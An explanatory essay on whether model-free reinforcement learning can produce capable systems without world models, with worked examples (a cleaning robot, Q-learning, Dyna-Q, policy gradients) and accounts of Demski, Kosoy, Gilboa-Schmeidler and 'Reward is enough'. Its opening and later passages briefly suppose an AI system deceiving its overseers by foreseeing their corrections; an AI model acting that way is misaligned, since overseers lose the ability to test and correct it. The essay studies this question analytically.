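# Whether model-free reinforcement learning can train AI systems without predictive world models

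## Model-free learning and world models: the definitions

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number scoring what just happened. A training algorithm adjusts the machine to collect more total reward in future. In model-free reinforcement learning, the algorithm works from the rewards the machine has experienced and never trains it to predict what will happen next.

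Such training raises two questions. The first is whether an agent must predict the outcomes of its actions to learn well, or only needs to learn how good each option is. The second, which concerns safety, is whether model-free training could produce a capable system that lacks the internal model it would need to deceive its overseers. *Oversight* means watching, testing, correcting and retraining AI systems, and a system that deceived its overseers would presumably have to foresee what they would do.

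Both answers depend on what "model" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Take a cleaning robot that starts each run in a hall.

- In the hall it can push the kitchen door or go back to its dock. Docking earns 2 points and ends the run.
- Four times in five the door opens, and the robot enters the kitchen and earns 1 point. Otherwise the door sticks, and the robot stays in the hall and earns nothing.
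- In the kitchen it can only clean, which earns 10 points and ends the run.

The hall and the kitchen are *states*. Pushing, docking and cleaning are *actions*, and the points are *rewards*. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed, such as "push in the hall, clean in the kitchen".

The *return* is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. If the door opens at once, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the door sticks once, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.

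A *value function* gives the expected return from each state. A *Q-value* gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. If the agent pushes the door in the hall, for example, it has a 0.8 probability of moving to the kitchen and a 0.2 probability of staying in the hall.

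In the 2018 draft of the second edition of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a learner as having a policy, rewards to learn from and a value function, and they treat a model of its surroundings as an optional fourth element. They put most weight on values, because a reward describes only the present step. For example, a robot might earn one point for opening a kitchen door and more for docking. If it went by immediate reward, it would dock every time, even when later rewards in the kitchen made opening the door the better choice.

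### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard example of a model-free algorithm. It keeps one number for each pair of state and action, its current estimate of the Q-value, and corrects that number after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has just reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. γ is the discount factor, and the step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

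Suppose the robot's estimate for pushing the door is 4. It pushes, the door opens, and it receives a reward of 1. Its highest estimate for any action in the kitchen is 10. With a discount of 0.9, the updated value of the push is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 6 more than the old estimate. With a step size of 0.5, the algorithm closes half the gap, so the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. A second success would raise it to 8.5.

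No term in this formula predicts the next state. The algorithm gets the next state, s′, only after the robot has arrived there, uses it to look up a number, and then discards it. When the robot is next in the hall, it compares its estimates for pushing and docking and chooses the action with the larger one. Neither estimate describes the kitchen, and both would be the same if the door led to a garden where raking leaves earned 10 points.

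Model-free learning can therefore still involve prediction. A Q-value is a prediction, and Sutton and Barto describe values as predictions of rewards. But a Q-learner never predicts the event that produces the reward. Neither do policy-gradient methods, another model-free family, which adjust the policy directly.

### Learning a model and planning with it

According to Hester and Stone, a model-free method updates its value function directly from experience, while a model-based method uses experience to learn a model and then updates the value function by planning over that model. Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. A *distribution model* lists every possible outcome with its probability, and a *sample model* produces one outcome at a time, like a program that simulates dice rolls.

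In the robot's case, the learner could count what happens at the door. If the door opens in 80 of 100 attempts, it estimates the transition probability at 0.8. It can then calculate the value of pushing as 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) for the times the door opens, plus 0.2 × 0.9 times the value of being back in the hall. Solving this gives about 9.76. A Q-learner approaches the same figure by trial and error, without estimating the transition probability.

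The two routes lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose somebody locks the door permanently. A Q-learner that always takes the option with the higher estimate, and starts with an estimate of 9.76 for the door and a step size of 0.5, will push the door 31 times before that estimate falls below the 2 points for docking. Each failure lowers the estimate by only 5 per cent, because the robot is still in the hall and the update uses the same inflated estimate as the hall's value.

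A learner with a model can make most of these updates without touching the door. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, a class of systems that combine trial-and-error learning with planning on a learned model. The simplest version, Dyna-Q, records the latest result of each action in each state, then applies the Q-learning update to simulated repetitions of those actions. After one failed push, its model contains the result "stay in the hall, no reward", so it can make the remaining 30 updates in simulation.

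A model does not guarantee this advantage, though. Dyna-Q stores only the latest result, so with enough imagined repetitions it would also send the robot to its dock after a door had merely stuck. The learner that counts outcomes can instead adapt too slowly. With 80 openings recorded in 100 attempts, it would need more than 3,000 failures before planning favoured the dock. Sutton and Barto note that learning through a model often makes fuller use of limited experience, while direct learning is simpler and avoids any bias in the model's design.

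Their own demonstration uses a maze with 47 states and a reward only at the goal. Dyna-Q reached near-optimal performance in about three episodes with 50 imagined updates per real step. It took about five episodes with five imagined updates and about 25 with none. A deterministic maze favours the model, because a single visit is enough to record a transition correctly. But Dyna-Q without its model steps is plain Q-learning, and it also reached a near-optimal policy.

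### Three claims in one phrase

Somebody who says that a system "has a world model" may be making any of these claims:

- Its designers built a component to predict the environment. This is an *explicit* world model, like the table in Dyna-Q.
- An observer can recover predictive information from the system. Where nobody trained the system to predict, this is an *implicit* world model.
- The system represents the predictive information internally and uses it to choose its actions.

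Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. An engineer can give a robot an accurate predictor and never connect it to the motors. Recovering a model from an agent's behavior also doesn't show that the agent uses it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can extract a model of the environment from the choices of certain capable agents. They state that their result shows that the policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent plans with it.

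The distinction matters particularly for safety, because deception that relies on foresight requires a system to use its predictions. Information that only an outside analyst can extract, using a calculation the system never performs, would not help the system anticipate anything.

Researchers also disagree about what a world model must contain. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts a narrow definition with a broad one. Under the narrow definition, common in model-based reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Under the broad one, it is a general-purpose simulator that supports counterfactual reasoning and planning at several levels of detail. Some systems are also called world models although they predict only rewards, values and other quantities useful for planning.

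Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition function with bounded error. If the true probability of a transition is P and the estimate is P̂, then |P̂ − P| must be at most some limit ε. A robot that estimates 0.75 for a door that opens with probability 0.8 has an error of 0.05. This definition suits the question about oversight because foreseeing a correction means predicting what will follow an action. It also allows for degrees of accuracy, so a model can be accurate about doors but useless for predicting people.

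### What it takes for a network to contain a model

A transition function describes the environment but doesn't specify how a neural network might encode that function. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives an exact definition of a world model inside a network, with a robot vacuum cleaner as one of its examples.

Call the real room W. A camera turns it into input data X, by an observation function α. The network turns the input into motor commands Y, and it does so in two stages: f₁ maps the input to internal activations Z, and f₂ maps those activations to the commands. The candidate world model M is much simpler than the room, for instance a position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if two routes from the room to the floor plan agree:

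φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

On the left, φ gives the robot's position directly from the room, as measuring it with a tape would. On the right, the camera takes a picture, the network computes activations from it, and a function g computes the position from those activations. In practice, the two positions need to agree only approximately.

The definition would be trivial to satisfy if φ and g could be any functions, because a sufficiently elaborate g could do all the computation itself. Li and colleagues therefore require both to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. The usual choice for g is a linear function, a weighted sum of activations. Researchers call such a function a *probe* and train it on recorded activations.

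Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the raw input. If the camera image already contained the coordinates, finding them in the activations would show nothing about the network.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output. A network whose task is to announce the robot's position will of course contain the position.
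- It is *causal* if it makes a difference to what the network does.

Researchers can test whether a representation has a causal effect on a network's output by changing the representation and observing the result. Li and colleagues take their example from Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. The neuron represented an aspect of the world and influenced the output, though it was far from determining each character.

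All of this concerns the present state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A robot whose activations encode "I am in the hall" represents where it is. To model how states change, it would also have to encode that pushing the door will probably lead to the kitchen and that docking will not. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction and reserve "world model" for models that predict the effects of actions. Finding a map inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network can compute where an action would lead before taking it.

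### The algorithm and the system it produces

"Model-free" describes a training algorithm in which no component is designed to predict the environment. The trained system may still contain a world model, and whether it does depends a good deal on what was available to the algorithm during training.

The robot's algorithm trained no predictor, and its table of three Q-values has no room for one. But in a neural network, training adjusts thousands or billions of weights towards higher reward, and the update rule allows weights that compute predictions. If predicting the next state helps the network estimate returns, training on reward alone may produce weights that do so. Li and colleagues observe that the designers of model-based systems decide where the model sits and how it is learned. In model-free systems, researchers have to look for a model, and some report finding internal representations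 that resemble maps.

A model-based algorithm can also produce a system with no world model. Dyna-Q is model-based, but it chooses its actions from the Q-values alone. Deleting the model after training would not change the agent's behavior, as long as the agent has nothing new to learn. Knowing whether a training method is model-based or model-free is therefore not enough to tell whether the trained system contains a world model.

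### A thermostat, a lookup table and a recurrent network

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 has a policy and pursues something like a goal. It has no built-in predictor, and you can't tell from its two thresholds how fast the room warms, because the same settings work in a cottage and a concert hall. It has an internal state that tracks the temperature and controls the switch, but under Li and colleagues' conditions that state is not a learned model, because the temperature was already in the input.

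Some writers would still call the thermostat a model of the room, citing a theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows, under strong assumptions, only that a certain kind of regulator has a deterministic policy, which could be as uninformative as taking the same action in every state.

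Definitions of a world model differ on whether a lookup table counts as one. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves so far. Although its predictions are perfect, they think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. It would still meet Sutton and Barto's definition, which requires only something an agent can use to predict, and the model in Dyna-Q is itself a lookup table. The disagreement is about generalisation, because a table covers only the cases listed in it. An agent with a table of predictions could avoid a punishment it had met before in the same situation, but it could not use the table to anticipate a new kind of test.

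The robot's table of Q-values is weaker still, because it lists returns but not outcomes. Someone who already knew the rewards, the discount and the two places where a push could end might be able to calculate the 0.8 from the 9.76, but the table alone does not determine it.

The definitions largely leave open whether a recurrent network trained by a model-free method contains a world model. Such a network carries activations forward from one step to the next, so earlier observations can influence later choices. Suppose a designer removes the robot's camera, leaves it only a bump sensor, and trains a recurrent network by Q-learning. The designer has not built a predictor, but the robot will clean badly unless its activations track its position, so training favours representing position.

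To look for a world model in the robot's network, an experimenter would train a probe to read the robot's position from the activations. To check that the network uses this information, she would change the activations that stand for "hall" into those that stand for "kitchen" and see whether the robot starts to clean. Even if it did, this would not show that the network plans. To track its position without seeing, the network must combine its last position with its last action, which amounts to applying part of the transition function after the action has happened. Planning requires applying it before acting, to actions that the robot may never take. A network could track its position without being able to plan, so testing for planning would require a different experiment. The experimenter would probe for the predicted result of each available action, alter one of those predictions, and see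 whether the robot's choice changes.

### Brooks and intelligence without representation

The strong model-free position is that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model in any of these senses. It goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) against dividing an intelligent system into processing units that pass representations to one another. He proposed parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action, with no central system to maintain a picture of the whole. He reported that a series of mobile robots built this way operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

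Richens and colleagues summarize his view as "the world is its own best model." A robot that can look at the door doesn't need to store a description of it. They say the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported this view, but they argue that it fails for sufficiently general agents.

It is less clear how radical Brooks meant to be. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a retrospective on the paper, quotes a later text in which Brooks says critics often thought he advocated no representation at all. In that text, he criticizes the more specific expectation that an intelligent system needs an objective model of the world, with distinct entities that it identifies and tracks over time. A robot could lack such a model and still hold some information about its surroundings.

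Brooks's robots are good evidence that a machine with no central model can behave usefully, but weaker evidence about learning, because he designed their behaviours by hand instead of training them by reward. They also worked in conditions that suit his principle, since an office robot can always take another reading of the obstacle in front of it. An agent that has to act in anticipation of an inspection's result cannot sense that result, so it needs either a prediction of it or a habit shaped by earlier rewards.

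## The argument that reward feedback is enough

An agent can make the same choice out of habit or by prediction, and rational choice theory is mainly about choices. The view that an agent can learn everything it needs from reward starts from this point.

### Acts, outcomes and rankings

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose. In the standard version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, a *state* is a way the world might be, an *outcome* is what the agent ends up with, and an *act* assigns an outcome to each state. The agent has a probability P(s) for each state and a utility u, a number measuring desirability, for each outcome. The worth of an act f is its average utility:

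EU(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s))

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* retells Savage's example of a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, where a rotten egg would spoil the other five, or into a separate dish, which he would have to wash. Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 10, a five-egg omelet 8 and no omelet 0, and washing the dish subtracts 1. If the egg is fresh with probability p, breaking it into the bowl has an expected value of 10p, and using the dish has an expected value of 9p + 7(1 − p). The bowl is better only if p is above 7/8.

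Suppose one cook thinks the egg is 60 per cent likely to be fresh, so he values the bowl at 6 and the dish at 8.2. Another puts the chance at 10 per cent and values them at 1 and 7.2. Both use the dish, although they disagree sharply about what will happen. A third cook who had no opinion about eggs, and had noticed only that using the dish tends to turn out better, would also use it.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, does without separate states. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I break the egg into the dish". Its desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probability given the act:

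Des(A) = Σ P(O | A) Des(A and O)

The probabilities P(O | A) resemble the cleaning robot's transition function, and the desirability of an act resembles a Q-value. In both theories, the agent's choice depends only on how it ranks the acts. A learner that got the ranking right by averaging past results would choose as well as one that had worked out every probability.

However, adding options can reveal differences in belief. Suppose the cooks can also throw the sixth egg away unopened, which gives a five-egg omelet with no dish to wash, worth 8. The first cook still prefers to use the dish, with an expected value of 8.2, but the second now throws the egg away. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability for every event. In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete ranking usually doesn't determine the probabilities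 fully. An agent with few options can therefore choose well with poor beliefs or none, but it can tolerate less error as its options multiply.

### Demski's argument

In 2019, Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked why an agent should learn by trying to predict at all. He was debating with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents. She had argued that an agent can judge its hypotheses by how well they predict its observations, with no need for logical reasoning. Demski replied that the same demand for justification could be turned on prediction. His argument runs as follows:

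1. Predicting observations matters only in so far as it helps the agent earn reward.
2. A learner can judge strategies by the average reward they earn, without asking them to predict anything.
3. A strategy can still make predictions internally, and learn from them.
4. So a model-based learner has no advantage over a model-free one, except a better prior over strategies.

A strategy here is a program that takes in observations, updates its internal state and chooses actions. The *prior* is the weight the learner gives each strategy before receiving any reward. A model-based learner starts with most of its weight on strategies that predict and plan, while a model-free learner may have to find them among many useless ones.

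Demski did not want to give up on prediction. He suspected that the usual mathematical frameworks, including the one based on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, provided no better argument for it. But he considered this a weakness of the frameworks, because he expected any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn from prediction, whether or not its designers had built that in.

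Prediction is plausibly just a means to reward, but an agent may still need it. Demski argues that an agent gets little feedback on earning reward, the task it cares about, but a great deal on prediction, which it cares about only as a means. A robot that crosses a building to earn one point may record thousands of camera images on the way, and it can use every image to correct a prediction. Demski thought an agent should predict until it has an effective strategy and can largely stop after that.

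### Watching, first attempts and missing rewards

Demski doubts that the argument holds when average reward gives the learner little or no information. One such case is learning by observation, where a model-based agent can improve its model before it takes any action.

Suppose a machine earns a point for opening a combination lock with 10,000 possible codes. If it learns only from which codes earn the point, it will need about 5,000 attempts on average to open the lock, compared with one attempt if it has watched somebody open the lock and predicts that the same code will work again.

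A reward-only learner could match this, because one of its strategies might be to enter the last code that anybody used. It would favour that strategy only if the strategy had already earned rewards on other locks, or if its prior favoured the strategy from the start. A machine can learn through reward to learn by watching, but only if watching has led to rewards before. Such training histories may not be rare, since *General agents need world models* cites growing evidence that agents trained without a model may learn one implicitly, and may even learn to plan.

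First attempts raise a similar problem, because an average of past rewards includes no data on an action that nobody has tried. Some mistakes, such as driving off the top of a staircase, also leave no chance to try again. Prediction does not fully solve this, since an agent that accurately predicts what it observes can still be wrong about the effects of its own actions. Even so, if an agent acted effectively in a situation it had observed but never intervened in, Demski would infer that some part of it was learning from perception, even if its overall design was model-free. He did not mean this as a formal test, since no learning agent gets everything right the first time.

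The hardest case for the argument is an agent that gets no feedback about utility. In Savage's theory, an outcome has utility whether or not the agent ever finds out that it occurred. Someone who plants an oak for her great-grandchildren wants the tree to survive, but she will never receive a reward that shows whether it did. So she cannot judge strategies by their average reward. She can only test her beliefs by their other predictions, such as those about soil and seedlings, and use those beliefs to infer how the tree will do.

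Demski first called this a dire situation for learning theory. Kosoy disagreed, because she had already formalised agents that can get feedback about utility, though such an agent can't always get it and has to give something up to get it. Demski then narrowed his claim to reinforcement learning, and Kosoy suggested that an agent could learn about an unobservable reward by communicating with a user who knows what it is. Neither proposal supports the premise that average reward is all a learner needs, because both require the agent to do more than wait for a reward after each step.

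### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy's main objection was to the way Demski had framed the question. He was asking what happens inside an algorithm, while she asks which guarantees an algorithm satisfies and doesn't directly care whether it is model-based or model-free. The guarantee she often looks for is a limit on *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy would have earned. Over n runs, if V* is the best achievable expected return and Rᵢ is the return on run i, this is:

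Regret = n V* − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

The cleaning robot's best policy is to push the kitchen door, which has an expected return of about 9.76. A robot that always docks gets a return of 2, so its regret grows by 7.76 each run. A useful bound on total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, n, so the average shortfall per run shrinks towards zero.

This formula doesn't include prediction. Kosoy said that, by Demski's reasoning, regret bounds should belong to model-free learning. But the algorithms she uses to prove them rely on *posterior sampling*, which is model-based. The agent keeps a probability for each of several models of its environment. It draws one model at random according to those probabilities, takes the actions that would be best if that model were true, and then raises or lowers the probability of each model according to how well that model predicted the result.

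Suppose the robot starts with equal confidence in two models, one in which the door opens four times in five and one in which it is locked. It pushes when it samples the first model. A failed push has probability 0.2 under the first model and 1 under the second, so after one failure the probability that the door works falls from 50 per cent to about 17. After a second failure it is below 4 per cent, and the robot will nearly always dock. The Q-learner with a locked door needed 31 pushes, but it had started out far more confident that the door worked.

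Posterior sampling justifies prediction in terms of reward alone, since predicting provably keeps the agent's regret low. This is a good answer to the objection that prediction is an arbitrary addition to reward learning. It doesn't show that prediction is necessary, because a regret bound constrains only the results, and a model-free algorithm with the same results would also satisfy it. Kosoy also acknowledged that a kind of model is involved before any algorithm is chosen. The Bayesian definition of regret uses a prior over environments, and the size of the bound depends on that prior.

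### Choosing from remembered cases

Demski described reward-only learning informally, but the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already worked out a theory of choice that needs no predictions. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), they propose that people facing an unfamiliar decision choose the act that has done best in similar past cases.

Their book motivates the idea with the example of a couple hiring a nanny. To apply Savage's theory, the couple would have to list states of the world that specify how every candidate would perform in every respect, including honesty, tidiness and loyalty, and give each state a probability. Few people could do this. Instead, they ask for references, which report how a candidate performed for other families, and give most weight to those from families like their own.

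In the theory, a case consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. The agent has a memory M of cases, a function s(p, q) that scores the similarity of two problems between 0 and 1, and a utility u for each result. Faced with a new problem p, it gives each act the score

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

where the sum covers only the remembered cases in which somebody chose a. The agent then picks the act with the highest score. The formula looks like expected utility, but the weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. An act that nobody has tried scores zero.

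Because of that zero, the agent's choice depends on which results count as good. Gilboa and Schmeidler measure utility from an *aspiration level*, the payoff at which the agent is just satisfied. Suppose act a has paid 1 on each of ten occasions, act b has paid 4 on each of two, and all the cases are equally similar to the present one. With an aspiration level of 0, a scores 10 and b scores 8, so the agent chooses the worse act because it has used that act more often. With an aspiration level of 2, a scores 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 and b scores 2 × (4 − 2) = 4. Act b scores higher at any aspiration level above 0.25.

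An agent with a low aspiration level may also stop exploring. If the cleaning robot docks on its first run and its aspiration level is 0, docking scores 2 and pushing the door scores 0, so it will always dock. With an aspiration level of 5, docking scores −3, which is below the door's 0, so the robot tries the door.

In *Case-Based Optimization* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler show that this problem has a solution if the agent adjusts its aspirations in a way they call realistic but ambitious. If the same decision problem recurs for long enough, the agent ends up choosing only acts that maximise expected utility, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. It can therefore make the choices that Savage's theory recommends without forming beliefs about states of the world.

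The theory also helps with learning by watching, because an agent's memory can include other people's cases. The couple can learn from another family's reference without modelling how nannies behave. But to have a case, they need to know what the family did, how it turned out and how much they would have liked the result themselves, which watching events alone would not tell them.

One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's own examples shows that remembered results are not always enough to choose well. Jane takes road A to the airport, arrives on time and hears on the way that road B was closed. A week later she should obviously take road A again. But if she had high aspirations and was only moderately pleased with road A, the formula could favor road B, for which she has no remembered results. To avoid this, Gilboa and Schmeidler let her memory include a hypothetical case in which she took road B and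 arrived late. That case is a prediction based on knowing how a road closure affects a journey, not a record of a reward she received.

### Testing strategies against their promises

In Demski's argument, the learner compares whole strategies and ignores how they work. He later helped formalize this idea in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which describes an agent that faces a long sequence of decision problems. In each round, the agent picks one option, estimates the reward it will get and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't estimate rewards for the options it rejects, and the theory doesn't define what those rewards would have been.

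The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards, on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

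In one example, the agent chooses each round between a sure payment x and a bet that pays 1 if some very distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which no real computer could do. Suppose the agent can compute nothing that distinguishes the digits from coin tosses. A hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.7 will fall short by about 20 points in 100 tests, so the agent can reject it. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 will slightly exceed its promise on average, so the agent cannot reject it forever and must eventually estimate a reward of at least 0.49. By the same reasoning, it cannot keep ignoring a hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises x. In the long run, the agent takes the bet in nearly all rounds where x is below one half and the payment in nearly all rounds where x is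 above one half.

In some problems, an agent cannot consistently know what its options are worth. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew the value of both options and always chose the better one would also know which one it was going to choose. But choosing the first would make the second worth more, and choosing the second would make the first worth more, so no such agent can exist. An agent that only compares the rewards it was promised with the rewards it receives avoids this problem and learns to take the 0.5. This is an advantage of learning from reward, though it depends on an environment that reacts to the agent's own decision procedure.

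The theory still allows an agent to use models. The hypotheses can be any programs that run fast enough, so one of them might simulate the environment in detail before it makes a promise. The agent would judge that program by the same accounts it uses for one that always gives the same advice. This is Demski's premise about internal prediction in mathematical form.

The guarantees also don't address his worry about first attempts. They hold only in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that an agent need not treat the digits of π as coin tosses from the start. The agent is also *myopic*, meaning it aims only at the reward for the present decision, so in the hall it would learn to dock. A designer could avoid this by treating each run as a single decision between complete policies. The agent would then learn to push, but it would receive one total reward per run and no indication of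 which action had earned it.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence can all be explained as ways of earning more reward. They argue that earning a simple reward in a complex environment requires many abilities at once, so a trainer doesn't have to reward each one separately. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them.

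In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues leave the design of the agent open and mention learning a model and planning with it as possible ways to maximise reward, so they are not arguing against prediction. They also expect prediction to emerge where it increases reward. They argue that an agent that can anticipate and influence others will typically get more reward, so an environment containing other agents may require bluffing and hiding information. If they are right, training on reward alone in such an environment would tend to produce foresight, even if the designers had not built a component for it.

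Silver and colleagues' main example, the game-playing program AlphaZero, is better evidence for their claim about reward than for any claim about model-free learning. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward based only on wins and losses, but it chose its moves by searching ahead with the rules of the game, which its designers had supplied. Programs that learned Atari games from the score are closer to model-free learning. Silver and colleagues accept that all their examples are far narrower than the natural world.

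"Reward is enough" also makes two concessions that bear on Demski's doubts. It offers no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and it accepts that some knowledge has to come before experience. For example, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn what lions do. Evolution supplies that knowledge in animals, and designers supply it in machines. In Demski's terms, this knowledge is part of the prior.

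Several critics think the thesis takes too much of this for granted. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward fails to explain knowledge, perception, language and most of the other abilities on the list, and connects the thesis with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complains that Silver and colleagues overlook the representations their systems depend on. The cleaning robot illustrates his point. It can learn from three Q-values because somebody has already divided its world into a hall and a kitchen and listed the actions available in each, so reward only has to select among them.

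This criticism does not refute the hypothesis, since evolution, driven by reproductive success, could have produced the representations too. But it makes the hypothesis less useful as a guide to engineering. If it takes evolution to find a good representation, an engineer with only a reward signal and a few years may need to supply the representation.

Another group of critics objects to expressing reward as a single number. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), Roijers, Hayes and colleagues argue that the ability to weigh conflicting objectives is a critical part of intelligence and that maximising one number handles it inadequately. Silver and colleagues prefer single-number methods, which they consider more general than methods that keep several objectives separate. They point out that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. A longer 2021 paper, also titled *Scalar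 reward is not enough*, contests their preference.

That works as long as the weights stay the same. Suppose the robot's owner decides to penalize noise, and cleaning is noisy. The robot's estimate of 9.76 for pushing the door combines everything that used to follow, so the robot cannot work out how much to subtract and has to learn the new value from new rewards. A robot that could predict that pushing the door leads to cleaning could recalculate the value as soon as it knew the penalty.

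### What the argument establishes

Demski is right that decision theory does not require a learner to score its hypotheses by how well they predict. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents can even arrive at the best choices in a recurring problem without predicting anything.

The argument is much weaker as evidence that a capable system could lack a world model. A reward-only learner can match a model-based learner at learning by watching or succeeding on first attempts only if its strategies predict internally, which means the trained system contains predictive information. Without such strategies, the system loses those abilities, and Demski's conclusion that it lacks only a better prior no longer holds.

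Even where the conclusion holds, the advantage described as "only a better prior" can be large. On the combination lock, it meant one attempt instead of about 5,000. How much a learner loses by relying on reward depends on how often its problems recur, how soon the rewards arrive and how many of its mistakes it can survive, none of which follows from a theory of rational choice.

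## What learning from reward assumes and what it costs

How much experience a learner needs depends on both its algorithm and its environment. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, are the clearest case of learning from reward alone. A short derivation shows why they work without the transition function.

### Why the transition function drops out

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. This probability depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. A *trajectory* τ is the record of one run, with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. Its probability is a product of terms from the environment and terms from the policy:

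P(τ) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The designer wants to raise the expected return J, which is the return R(τ) of each possible trajectory weighted by its probability:

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

The gradient ∇J tells her how J changes as θ changes. The return of a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

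∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ)

By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log P(τ) = ∇P(τ) / P(τ), so she can replace ∇P(τ) with P(τ) ∇log P(τ):

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

Now she differentiates the three parts of log P(τ). The starting state and the transitions belong to the environment and don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero. Only the policy terms remain:

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) [ Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

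The transition probabilities still affect how often each trajectory occurs, through the weight P(τ). But the algorithm doesn't need their values, because running the policy samples trajectories according to P(τ). It averages R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) over a batch of runs and moves θ a small step in that direction. The basic version of this algorithm is REINFORCE.

Suppose the cleaning robot pushes the kitchen door with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single adjustable number, and docks otherwise. Then ∇log π is 1 − p for a push and −p for docking. At p = 0.5, a run in which the door opens at once has a return of 10 and contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the gradient estimate. A run in which the robot docks at once has a return of 2 and contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1. Each run makes the action the robot took more likely, but the increase is larger for the push. The calculation doesn't use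 the door's 0.8 probability of opening.

The transition terms vanish only if the environment's behavior depends on θ solely through the agent's actions. If someone read the robot's weights before each run and locked the door whenever p was high, the transition probabilities would depend on θ directly, and the formula would be missing a term.

### Demski's list of hidden assumptions

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski argues that model-free learning still depends on models in a loose sense. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy. A company with falling profits can trace them to weak sales or high production costs because it understands something about its own business. A learner that saw only the profit figure would not know what to change. According to Demski, model-free methods get around this by making assumptions:

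- **Repeated trials.** The learner judges a policy by running it many times, usually in a simulator. Demski considers this cheating, because the simulator is a good model of the environment.
- **Self-contained episodes.** Designers divide experience into runs and assume that actions in one run don't affect rewards in another. That is true of separate games of chess but not of days in an animal's life.
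- **Recurring situations.** The learner has to meet similar circumstances again for its averages to mean anything.
- **A critic.** In *actor-critic* methods, one component learns to predict the expected return, and the policy learns from changes in that prediction.

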